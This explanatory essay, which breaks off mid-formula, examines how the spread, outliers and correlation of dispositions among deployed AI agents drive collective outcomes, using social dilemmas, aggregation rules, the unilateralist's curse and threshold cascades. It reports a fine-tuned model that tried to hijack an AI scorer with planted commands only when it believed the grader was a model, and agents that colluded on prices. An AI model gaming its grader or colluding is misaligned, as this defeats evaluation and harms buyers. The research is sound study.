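# How the mix of dispositions among deployed AI agents shapes collective outcomes

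## What is a mix of dispositions, and what does its average leave out?

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network that generates text, chooses and takes actions such as running code, sending messages and placing orders. Companies and private users now run many such agents in the same markets, codebases and online forums, where each agent's actions become part of what the others see. The group's behavior depends in part on what its members are like. It might depend on their average behavior, on how much they differ, or on what a few unusual members do.

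A *disposition* is an agent's stable tendency to act in a certain way. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares dispositions to character traits, which can be largely independent of an agent's assigned goal but still affect how the agent pursues it. For example, two agents may both have the job of selling a used car at a good price, but only one lies about the mileage. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison risks treating software as a person. But a disposition is a pattern in behaviour, so an agent can have one without having an inner life, and one can estimate it by counting how often the agent acts that way.

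Part of a disposition is its *response rule*, which maps what other agents are doing to what this agent does. For example, an agent that follows the rule "cheat if three others are cheating" will appear honest when observed alone. Hammond and colleagues give a small demonstration of behaviour that depends on who else is present. They fine-tuned (trained further) an early open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that described how to manipulate language models with planted commands, then asked it for film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. The model tried to hijack the scorer in 4% of cases when told that the scorer was another language model, and never when told that it was a human. The 4% rate is weak evidence about current agents, because the model is old and its training had described the trick, but a test with only human graders would have found a rate of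 zero.

The *mix* of a population is how many of its agents have each disposition. If each agent's disposition is expressed as a number, such as the share of occasions on which it breaks its operator's rules, standard statistics can describe the mix. The *mean* is the average of those numbers. The *variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and it grows as the agents become less alike. An *outlier* is a rare agent whose disposition is far from the mean. *Correlation between agents* is the degree to which they misbehave on the same occasions more often than they would if they acted independently. It can't be calculated from the agents' individual rates, so measuring it requires observing several agents at once.

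The average of a group can describe almost none of its members. In the beauty contest, a guessing game used in economics, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. Human players in a 1995 experiment averaged 36.7. As *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) points out, that figure falls in a gap between a cluster of players at about 22 to 33 and a smaller cluster around 50 and above. Copies of a single language model cluster at one or two numbers. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, only widens those clusters. Randomness within each agent is distinct from differences between agents, even when both produce the same average.

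### Where the differences come from

Many agents run on a small number of underlying models, because only well-resourced companies can afford to build the best ones. The choice of model can therefore make agents alike or different. Most other influences reach the model as text. A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the *context*, which is everything the program sends to the model in a call, has to carry the agent's state and history, as *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) explains. The context can include the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests, saved memories and messages from other agents. Tools also matter, because two agents with the same tendencies may differ enormously in the harm they can do if one can read a calendar and the other can empty a bank account.

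Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, tried to separate some of these sources. They ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, and changed one layer of the set-up at a time. The average length of a post or comment ranged from 9 to 261 words when they changed the file describing the agent's personality, from 92 to 216 when they changed the model, and from 66 to 93 when they changed the operating rules and memory settings. This ranking of the layers deserves some caution, because one personality file told its agent to speak rarely, which accounts for part of the spread, and because chance is hard to rule out with only one agent per configuration. The study measured style and engagement, not misbehaviour.

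The same instruction can also affect some models more than others. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), a study of language models in the dividing role, reports that the system prompt of DeepSeek, a commercial chatbot, made several models markedly more generous but hardly changed others, including Claude. On forum moderation, *Toward Agentic Governance* (2026) reports that model version, provider, system prompt and whether the developer has released the model's weights each independently change how an agent responds to the same content. An operator who gives one instruction to a varied fleet should therefore not expect every agent to behave the same way.

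An agent's memory can change its disposition after deployment. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, let fifty agents, each with a written persona and a memory that it wrote itself, talk freely on three simulated platforms. At saved checkpoints, they gave an agent either the persona or the accumulated memory of another agent, then ran several personality tests on it. Either change moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor, with memory having a slightly larger effect. All twenty recipients had the same donor, an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, so the figure may not hold for milder personas. Still, if experience can change an agent that much, the mix measured at deployment may no longer exist a month later.

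### Three populations with the same average

Suppose 100 agents face the same series of occasions, one a day, and on each occasion an agent either misbehaves or does not. Here are three such populations, each with an average misbehaviour rate of 1%.

- In the *independent* population, every agent misbehaves 1% of the time, each at its own random moments.
- In the *one-rogue* population, 99 agents never misbehave and one always does.
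- In the *lockstep* population, all 100 misbehave together on 1% of occasions, and on the other 99% nobody does.

Suppose a tester picks one agent at random from each population and runs it through 1,000 scenarios. The agent from the independent population fails about ten times, or 1%. The agent from the lockstep population also fails about ten times, provided that the trigger for failure appears as often in the test as in use. The agent from the one-rogue population has a 99% chance of passing every scenario and a 1% chance of failing every one. Testing all 100 agents and averaging the results gives a failure rate of 1% for every population.

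| Population | Score of one agent picked at random | Chance that at least one agent misbehaves on a given day | Chance that 50 or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | about 1% | 63% | practically nil |
| One-rogue | 0%, or very rarely 100% | 100% | nil |
| Lockstep | about 1% | 1% | 1% |

(The 63% is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰.) Which population is most dangerous depends on the harm. If a single agent can do the damage, say by leaking a password, the one-rogue population is the worst and lockstep is by far the best. If the damage takes fifty agents selling the same asset on the same day, only the lockstep population poses a real risk. The remedies also differ. Removing one agent fixes the one-rogue population but does almost nothing for the others. Having a second agent check the first one's work helps a great deal when failures are independent, because both fail together only one time in 10,000,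 but it is useless in lockstep.

The variance of the individual rates reveals the rogue, but it is zero for both the independent and the lockstep populations. To tell those two apart, the tester would have to compare the records by date and see whether the failures coincide. Real models may well fall somewhere between the two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose identical wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

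*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025), a paper about using language models to imitate human societies, offers a handy way to check a question, which is to replace every agent with the population mean and see whether the question still has an answer. We can still say how many violations to expect in a year, because the answer is 365 in each population, but we can no longer say whether fifty agents will ever act at once.

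So far, no agent has reacted to any other. If the 99 well-behaved agents in the population with one rogue follow the rule "do what somebody else is already doing", all 100 will misbehave every day. A tester who examines each of those 99 alone will still give them all perfect scores.

### Social dilemmas

In these populations it is plain which acts are misbehaviour. Often it is not, because each agent is only doing well by its own user. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (looking after itself at the others' expense) but all lose if all defect. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or defect. With commonly used numbers, the payoffs are:

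| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 3, other 3 | you 0, other 5 |
| **You defect** | you 5, other 0 | you 1, other 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting therefore scores higher either way, but two players who both follow that reasoning get 1 each when they could have had 3. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs where the temptation to defect alone exceeds the reward for mutual cooperation, which exceeds the punishment for mutual defection, which exceeds the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone.

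The public goods game extends this to a group. Each of *n* players starts with an endowment *e* and puts some amount *c* into a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor *r* and divides it equally, so a player ends with

*e* − *c* + *r* × (sum of all contributions) / *n*

where *r* is greater than 1 but less than *n*. Take four players with 10 tokens each and a factor of 2. If all give everything, each ends with 20; if nobody gives, each keeps 10. But a token in the pot returns only half a token to its giver, so a player who keeps everything while the other three contribute ends with 25, and they end with 15. What happens over repeated rounds turns on the response rules in the group. A *conditional cooperator*, for example, gives if enough others do, and one free rider may or may not be enough to put it off.

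Hammond and colleagues suggest a low-stakes version involving AI. An automated assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. This is convenient if only one person has such an assistant, but if everybody has one, nobody can book dinner, even though every assistant has served its user faithfully.

### Average scores and multipolar risk

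An *average-case alignment metric* is a score that averages a model's behaviour over a set of test scenarios, usually with one agent at a time. A typical example is "refuses 99% of harmful requests". Such scores are easy to produce and compare, and they suit many purposes. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, objects that an excellent average can hide rare but severe failures, and that when losses have a long tail, the mean does not summarise what matters.

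Scale makes this worse even for a single model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that safety test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, whereas deployed models process billions a day. A behaviour that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but will occur about a thousand times in every billion. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolate from the queries most likely to produce it. This method forecasts one model's rare failures, but it does not show whether a thousand failures will be spread over the year or happen in the same minute, or how other agents will respond to them. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) calls current safety methods "pointwise" because they govern how one instance responds to one input.

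*Multipolar risk* is the risk of harm from the interaction of many AI systems, none of which controls the outcome. The word "multipolar" comes from discussions of the far future. The AI Alignment Forum's *Multipolar Scenarios* defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. Multipolar risk can also arise in less dramatic situations.

Hammond and colleagues (2025) argue that failures among interacting AI agents are a distinct problem. They sort these failures by the agents' goals and by how we want the agents to behave. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete, such as sellers in a market, may collude. Seven risk factors make these failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, difficulty in making credible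 commitments, goals or abilities that emerge only in the group, and new openings for attack.

One of their experiments shows how a mix can fail when neither of its parts is at fault. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for unspecialised copies.

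Hammond and colleagues conclude from such cases that alignment, meaning that an AI system acts on the values and preferences of whoever it works for, is not enough. Even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives may together produce disastrous results, yet developers test their systems in isolation. The logical point seems right, as the restaurant bookings show, but how often it matters in practice is harder to say. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends the same conclusion but concedes that the recent experiments it relies on do not establish that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they met. Some of the group's failure may therefore have come from flaws the individual agents already had.

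When the report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared in February 2025, the case for urgency was mostly a forecast. The Cooperative AI Foundation's short announcement of the same title said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged, but that large numbers of interacting agents would soon be the norm. By spring 2026, according to Wilson and colleagues, Moltbook alone had more than 200,000 agents, which had written about 15 million comments, largely to one another.

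## When does the average decide the outcome, and when do the extremes?

The same group of agents can be safe in one job and dangerous in another, depending on the *aggregation rule*, which is how individual actions combine into a collective outcome. Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to public goods, such as flood defences, add up. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as with a dyke that protects only as well as its lowest stretch. Under the best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, as when several laboratories look for the same vaccine. There are also threshold rules, under which something happens once enough members act.

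Suppose two fleets each have five agents, rated from 0 to 10 for how carefully they check their work. Every agent in the even fleet scores 6. The agents in the uneven fleet score 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which also average 6.

| Aggregation rule | Even fleet | Uneven fleet | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 30 | the mean |
| Minimum (weakest link) | 6 | 1 | the least careful agent |
| Maximum (best shot) | 6 | 9 | the most careful agent |
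| Threshold (three agents must reach 7) | fails | succeeds | the third most careful agent |

### An example of each rule

A sum is the mean multiplied by the number of agents, so where contributions add up, nothing else about the mix matters. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran a small asset market that works this way. In each of 50 periods, six language-model agents forecast the asset's next price, and the current price is

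(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everybody forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is what the future dividends are worth. If one agent forecasts 360 and the other five stay at 60, the average forecast is 110 and the price is just under 108, exactly as if all six had forecast 110.

Hirshleifer expected the weakest-link rule to apply where each member effectively has a veto. Price stability is an example, since one seller that keeps changing its price can unsettle a market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four cheap language models set prices in simulated markets with four sellers, and ran each combination of models 20 times. In every combination without GPT-5 nano, prices settled in at least 14 of the 20 runs. With one copy of GPT-5 nano they settled in five runs, with two copies in at most three, and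 with four copies in none. The result is partly built into the measure, because Lee counts a market as settled only when all four sellers have almost stopped changing their prices. But that definition would probably suit a buyer who wants to know tomorrow's price.

The best-shot rule applies when many agents search a program for a security flaw. The fleet succeeds as soon as one of them finds it, so adding a hundred poor searchers lowers the fleet's average skill but not its chance of success. Many harms follow the same rule. If one agent is enough to leak a password, whether it leaks depends on the most careless agent. A security engineer would call that agent the weakest link, which describes the same rule in terms of care instead of carelessness.

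Suppose five agents review each change to a codebase under a threshold rule that requires three approvals to merge. The third most lenient reviewer then decides the outcome. If somebody replaces the most lenient reviewer with one that approves everything, average leniency rises but no additional bad changes get through, provided the old reviewer would have approved those changes anyway. The deciding value is a *quantile*, the value below which a given share of the population falls. The median is the quantile for one half, and a rule that needs 90% of agents to act depends on a quantile near the reluctant end.

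Real cases often fall between these rules. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) analyses "weaker-link" and "better-shot" goods, which include Hirshleifer's two rules as extreme cases. For a weaker-link good, a contribution below the average lowers the result more than one equally far above the average raises it, but the lowest contribution alone does not determine the result.

The rule also affects how much members contribute. Under the best-shot rule, everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work, while under the weakest-link rule, a shirker reduces its own benefit along with everyone else's. Hirshleifer concluded that the usual shortfall in public goods is milder under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed this in experiments with human players.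 AI agents may or may not shirk in the same pattern, but an operator who measures an agent's diligence under one rule should not assume that the agent will be as diligent under another.

### When spread alone does harm

Even where harms add up, the mean of a trait may not determine the total harm. Suppose 100 trading agents place orders that average 10 units, and the damage from each agent's mistakes equals the square of its order size. If every agent trades 10 units, each does 100 units of damage, for a total of 10,000. If half trade 5 units and half trade 15, each does 25 or 225 units of damage, and the total rises to 12,500. If ten agents trade 100 units each and the other 90 trade nothing, the total is 100,000.

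This is an instance of *Jensen's inequality*. If harm *f*(*x*) rises faster than linearly with a trait *x*, then

average of *f*(*x*) ≥ *f*(average of *x*)

and the gap widens as the agents spread out. For squares, the gap equals the variance, which is 0, 25 and 900 in the three cases. Saxena and colleagues use the same identity to split up their agents' forecasting errors. The average squared error of the individual forecasts equals the squared error of the group's average forecast plus the variance of the forecasts around that average. In a market of six different models, the error of the average forecast accounted for 41% of the total, so more than half came from disagreement among the agents.

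The inequality reverses when each additional harmful act adds less harm than the last. The second agent to publish a password does less damage than the first, so for a fixed number of leaks, one agent that leaks everything about one account does less harm than many agents that each leak a little about different accounts.

The effect also depends on whether the curve applies to each agent or to their total. A server's delays may rise steeply with the total number of requests, but the server is equally slow whether 100 agents send ten requests each or one agent sends a thousand. Differences between agents are then irrelevant, but variation in the total over time increases the average delay. A load that swings between 500 and 1,500 requests causes more delay than a steady 1,000, and such swings are largest when the agents act at the same moments.

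### The chance of at least one bad act

If a single act is enough to cause the harm, what matters is the chance that anybody commits it. Suppose each of *N* agents does so with probability *p*, independently of the others. An agent refrains with probability 1 − *p*, all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, and the chance of at least one bad act is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If each agent has a one in 100,000 chance (*p*) of causing harm, a single agent is very safe. But if the agents act independently, the chance that at least one causes harm is 63% among 100,000 agents and 99.995% among a million.

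The average still correctly predicts ten bad acts from a million agents, even though a pass rate of 99.999% looks perfect. To bring the chance of any bad act among them down to 1%, each agent's chance of acting badly, *p*, would have to fall to about one in 100 million. A tester would need some 300 million runs without a failure to establish that rate with 95% confidence.

The formula assumes the agents fail independently. If they always fail together, a million agents are no more likely to produce a bad act than one is.

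### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also end up with its most extreme member's choice even when every member means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who can each undertake an initiative that affects all the others. Each agent cares only about the common good but acts on its own judgment of whether the initiative is worthwhile. They show that the group will undertake the initiative more often than is optimal, because the most optimistic agent's judgment decides whether it happens.

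Suppose, for example, that five AI agents audit the same company's accounts, and any of them can report it to the police for fraud. If the company is innocent, a report has a value of −1 on some scale, and if it is guilty, +1. Each agent estimates this value with a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and wants to report if its estimate is above zero. The chance of a report then depends on how many agents have to agree:

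| Who can trigger a report | Innocent company | Guilty company |
|---|---|---|
| A single auditor | 16% | 84% |
| Any one of five | 58% | 99.99% |
| Any three of five | 3% | 97% |
| Only all five together | 0.01% | 42% |

Going from one auditor to five, any of whom can flag a company, has more than tripled the risk to the innocent company, although no auditor has become less accurate. If all five must agree, the auditor least inclined to flag decides the outcome, and most guilty companies go free. If only three of the five must agree, the median auditor decides, which keeps both kinds of error low.

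*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with the winner's curse: the winning bidder at an auction tends to be someone who has overestimated what the item is worth. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less, and the auditors could make a similar adjustment without talking to one another. If each of the five auditors reports a company only when its estimate exceeds 1, the chance that an innocent company is reported falls from 58% to 11%, while the chance for a guilty one is still 97%. But each agent needs to know roughly how many others are making the same decision, and an agent that sees only its own task may not know that.

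Letting anyone act also makes good initiatives more likely, as the table's right-hand column shows, so the overall effect depends on how many of the available initiatives are bad and how bad they are. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that unilateral action has more often been a benefit, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle of conformity, which would have agents hold back from acting alone. That seems a fair objection to a general rule against unilateral action, but a weaker one for acts that can't be undone. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. Five copies of one model that misread the same invoice in the same way are equivalent to one auditor, so the risk to the innocent company drops back to 16%.

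### When agents copy or compensate

An agent's rule for responding to others can change all of these results. Actions are *strategic complements* if each agent's best response is to do more when the others do more, as when traders buy an asset because others are about to bid it up. They are *strategic substitutes* if the best response is to do less when the others do more, as when drivers choose between two roads.

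Haltiwanger and Waldman (1985), in *Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality*, asked whether sophisticated agents, who anticipate what others will do, have more influence in a mixed population than naive agents, who don't. They concluded that it depends on whether the agents' actions are complements or substitutes. Sophisticated agents gain by moving in the same direction as naive ones under complements, which amplifies the naive agents' mistakes, and by moving in the opposite direction under substitutes, which offsets those mistakes. Colin Camerer and Ernst Fehr made the argument more widely known in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* (2006), applying it to selfish and cooperative people as well as rational and irrational ones.

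Some arithmetic makes the size of the effect clearer. Suppose a tenth of the agents are stubborn and always take one unit of risk more than usual. The rest take *b* extra units for every extra unit in the population's average, *A*. Then

*A* = 0.1 + 0.9 × *b* × *A*, which gives *A* = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9*b*)

If the other agents ignore what happens around them (*b* = 0), the average rises by 0.1. If they copy most of it (*b* = 0.9), the average rises by 0.53. If they compensate for it to the same degree (*b* = −0.9), the average rises by only 0.055. If the agents were tested one at a time, all three populations would average 0.1.

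The formula holds only for moderate responses. Once *b* exceeds about 1.1, each round of copying is larger than the one before, which produces a cascade. Strong compensation causes growing swings when all agents adjust at once. With *b* = −2, for example, they respond to a small excess by cutting back too far, then respond to the shortfall by increasing too much.

Fehr and Tyran (2007), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, tested the argument on 76 students in Zurich. Groups of four set prices for 30 periods, and each player's earnings depended on their own price and the average price of the other three. Halfway through, new payoff tables lowered the equilibrium price (where no player gains by changing their own price) from 25 to 12.5. In one version of the game, the best reply to a higher average was a higher price, and in the other it was a lower price. The two versions were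 otherwise the same, including the cost of a given mistake.

In the first period after the change, prices under complements were 6.6 above the new equilibrium on average, and they took about twelve periods to come down. Under substitutes they were 1.2 below it and had adjusted by the second period. Amplification was one reason for the difference, but players under complements also formed worse expectations. Only 26% of them had rational expectations, compared with 49% under substitutes. Fehr and Tyran suggest that when players do best by staying close to the crowd, misjudging it does little harm and is easy to overlook. A later preprint, *The Effects of Focal Points and the Strategic Environment* (2018), attributes part of the contrast to eye-catching numbers in the payoff tables. Changing those numbers shrank the initial gap between complements and substitutes by 59%, so the effect of the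 strategic environment itself may be less than half of what Fehr and Tyran measured.

### Complements among AI agents

Forecasts are complements in the asset market of Saxena and colleagues, because higher forecasts raise the price and agents earn more the closer their forecasts are to it. When all six agents ran on the same model, the outcome was usually predictable. Markets of Qwen3-14B or OLMO-Think agents always produced a bubble, defined as a price above 300, five times the asset's worth, for at least three periods. In markets of Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini agents, the price stayed at or near the asset's worth of 60.

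Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market. Two were the bubble-forming models, and the other four had never formed a bubble in a market of identical models. Bubbles formed in about half of the 50 runs, including 12% in which the first 25 periods were fairly calm, so the majority did not reliably hold the price down. The runs differed only in their random seeds. Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini must have joined in, because the price rose well above about 655, the most it could have reached if both had kept forecasting 60.

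A further experiment put either Gemini-3-Flash or GPT-5 Mini in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, earned little, and switched to following the trend. Gemini-3-Flash forecast what the other agents would forecast, which made the bubbles steeper and earned it 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies. GPT-5 Mini extrapolated more cautiously, which slowed the bubbles down, and earned only 320. So even under complements, the amount of amplification depends on the particular agent's response rule, and here the more profitable rule was more destabilising. The evidence is limited because Saxena and colleagues tested only one market of six different models, and because both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini could identify the human experiment on which the market was based.

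Prices are usually complements too, since a seller can charge more when its rivals do. Lee scored each market on an index where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. The four models scored 0.40 on average when each traded only with its own copies, but 0.02 when all four shared a market. Gemini and DeepSeek scored 0.73 together, although their separate scores averaged 0.48. None of Lee's seven comparisons remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the individual numbers are uncertain. Still, averaging the models' scores among their own copies did not reliably predict the scores of mixed markets.

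### Substitutes among AI agents

In theory, when agents' actions are substitutes, some agents should offset the biases of others. The minority game is a simple test of this. An odd number of players repeatedly choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. If some players habitually choose side A, the others profit by choosing B, which evens out the sides.

In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), eleven agents played this game, some running on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each agent saw its own results and which side had won the last three rounds. A win scored +1 and a loss −1. A lone Pro agent outscored the Flash-Lite agents by 0.11 points per round, though with so few runs this could easily be chance. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points per round less than the Flash-Lite agents.

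The Pro agents lost because they tended to make the same choice at the same time. Six is a majority of eleven, so whichever side they all chose was the crowded one. The swings in the vote show the same pattern, growing from 0.89 with one Pro agent to 1.6 with six and 2.6 with eleven, on a scale where independent coin flips would produce 1. Agents that compensate may steady a population when there are only a few of them, but a large bloc compensating in unison creates a new imbalance.

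The Pro agents may not have been compensating at all. They chose against the Flash-Lite agents' lean only 54% of the time, and Chong and colleagues calculate that a shared habit unrelated to the crowd would have produced nearly the same loss. The pilot also tested only one pair of models, with one to three runs per setting. But other results point the same way. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language-model agents that shared a limited resource coordinated no better than humans or simple baselines. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), human players in a market with substitutes typically found the equilibrium within ten periods, while agents running on the much older GPT-3.5 behaved quite differently.

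To offset a minority, the other agents therefore need both an incentive to do the opposite and a way to avoid all doing it at once, such as each choosing partly at random. Chong and colleagues tried to encourage this by giving every agent a private random number each round. The Pro agents' choices became less alike in two of the three mixed populations where a comparison was possible, but the Pro agents did not regain an advantage, and few of their choices appeared to follow the number.

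## How can two populations with the same average end in opposite states?

An agent that copies others may do nothing until a certain number of them have acted, and then do the same. That number is its *threshold*, which can also be expressed as a share of the population. An agent with a threshold of 0 acts whatever the others do, while one with a threshold of 30 waits for thirty others. A *cascade* is a chain in which each new adopter brings the next agent past its threshold. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed that a single member can determine whether a cascade runs through the whole group or stops at once.

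His example is a crowd of 100 people in a square whose thresholds for joining a riot run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still breaks, but nobody will join a lone rioter, so the riot ends there. The replacement raises the average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

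Granovetter imagines newspaper reports on two almost identical crowds. One report describes a crowd of radicals, and the other describes a troublemaker and a group of solid citizens. Anyone investigating an AI incident could make the same mistake and conclude that a whole fleet was inclined to misbehave when 99 agents had only copied one rogue agent.

A group with a lower average threshold can even end up with fewer people acting. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, imagine a group in which everybody has a threshold of 1. Everyone is keen to act, but nobody will go first, so nothing happens. They also give the exact condition for a cascade to reach all *N* members of a group. For every number *L* from 0 to *N* − 1, more than *L* members must have a threshold of *L* or less. The cascade stops at the first *L* where this fails, which in Granovetter's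 altered crowd is 1.

### Where a cascade stops

For large populations it is easier to work with shares. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of the population whose threshold is *x* or less (the *cumulative distribution* of thresholds). If a share *r*(*t*) of the population is active at time *t*, then one step later everyone with a threshold of *r*(*t*) or less is active:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process comes to rest when the share stops changing, which means that

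*r* = *F*(*r*)

On a graph, these resting points (equilibria) lie where the curve *F* meets the diagonal. There may be several, and a population that starts from zero reaches the lowest one. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, the existence of several equilibria was the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied similar models at about the same time as Granovetter, while Granovetter asked which equilibrium a population reaches from zero.

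Some equilibria survive a disturbance and others don't. Suppose a population is at an equilibrium *r*\* and something adds a small share *δ* of active agents. One step later the active share is

*F*(*r*\* + *δ*) ≈ *r*\* + *F*′(*r*\*) × *δ*

where *F*′ is the slope of the curve. Each further step multiplies the disturbance by the slope again. If the slope is below 1, the disturbance dies away and the equilibrium is stable. If it is above 1, the disturbance grows and the population moves somewhere else. The slope is the number of further agents that each extra active agent sets off.

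In a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10, the cumulative curve meets the diagonal at about 1, about 14.4 and almost 100 rioters, with slopes of roughly 0.2, 2.3 and 0. Without outside influence, the crowd stays at one rioter. If outsiders drew in 15 people at once, the number would climb to nearly 100, but if they drew in only 14, it would fall back to one, provided that people leave when the riot is too small for them.

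### More spread can mean more rioters or fewer

Granovetter kept the mean threshold at 25 and increased the standard deviation. The number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. After that it declines, and it approaches 50 as the spread grows without limit. Solving *r* = *F*(*r*) for a few values shows how abrupt the change is:

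| Standard deviation of thresholds (mean 25) | Rioters out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 |
| 13 | 100 |
| 30 | 99 |
| 50 | 90 |
| 100 | 66 |

With little spread, hardly anyone has a threshold low enough to start the riot. As the spread grows, the low equilibrium moves up and the unstable one moves down, until they meet at a spread of 12.2, where the curve just touches the diagonal. With any more spread, both disappear and the riot grows until almost everybody has joined. Increasing the spread further adds instigators, who are no longer needed, and people with thresholds above 100, who never join. In the limit, half the crowd riots unprompted and the other half never riots.

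*Institutional Harm Through Threshold Cascades* (Harris and Topaz, 2026), which studies how harmful behaviour spreads in organisations, gives a smaller example. Ten people with thresholds from 0 to 9 have an average threshold of 4.5, and all ten end up acting. Five people with threshold 0 and five with threshold 9 have the same average and a wider spread, but only the first five act, because the others are waiting for nine people to act. One could add a group with hardly any spread, in which half the members have threshold 4, half have threshold 5, and nobody acts.

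The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. Suppose crowds of 100 form at random in a large city where each threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. Granovetter calculates that 37% of these crowds contain no instigator, and that another 14% contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So 51% of the crowds have at most one rioter, although everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. Two fleets of agents from the same source could likewise behave in opposite ways, even if their developers made them the same way.

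One might expect randomness in individual behaviour to make matters less predictable still. Macy and Evtushenko found the reverse. They drew crowds of 100 from Granovetter's normal distribution at its critical point, with mean 25 and standard deviation 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. Then they let each person act with probability

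1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold and *L* the percentage already active. People now departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time, and every crowd reached full participation within about 25 steps. A gap in the thresholds stops a crowd of strict rule-followers for good, but a person who acts too early by accident can bridge it. Groups of 1,000 needed only about ten steps, while in groups of ten the outcome stayed very uncertain. Accidents also started some cascades that had no instigators, and they never stopped one that would otherwise have succeeded. Since the output of language models is partly random, a large fleet may well get past gaps that would halt it on paper.

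### When agents see only their neighbours

In these models everybody watches everybody else. Granovetter reports simulations in which people give their friends more weight than strangers. In these simulations, the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99 most often ended up with one rioter instead of 100. The altered crowd, which had already ended up with one rioter when everyone counted equally, hardly changed.

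In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, Watts (2002) studies agents that each see only their neighbours in a sparse network. An agent acts once the fraction of its neighbours that have acted reaches its threshold, and it never goes back. If a single agent starts in a large random network, the agents around it will at first see only one active neighbour each. An agent with *k* neighbours responds to that only if its threshold is 1/*k* or less, and Watts calls such agents *vulnerable*. With a threshold of 0.2, for example, an agent is vulnerable if it has at most five neighbours.

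Whether the activity spreads depends on how many new exposures each exposure leads to. Let *p*ₖ be the share of agents with *k* neighbours, *z* the average number of neighbours, and *ρ*ₖ the probability that an agent with *k* neighbours is vulnerable. Well-connected agents are at the end of more links, so the agent at the end of a random link has *k* neighbours with probability *k* × *p*ₖ / *z*. If it is vulnerable, it becomes active and exposes its *k* − 1 other neighbours. Adding up over all *k*, each exposure leads on average to

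Σ *k*(*k* − 1) *ρ*ₖ *p*ₖ / *z*

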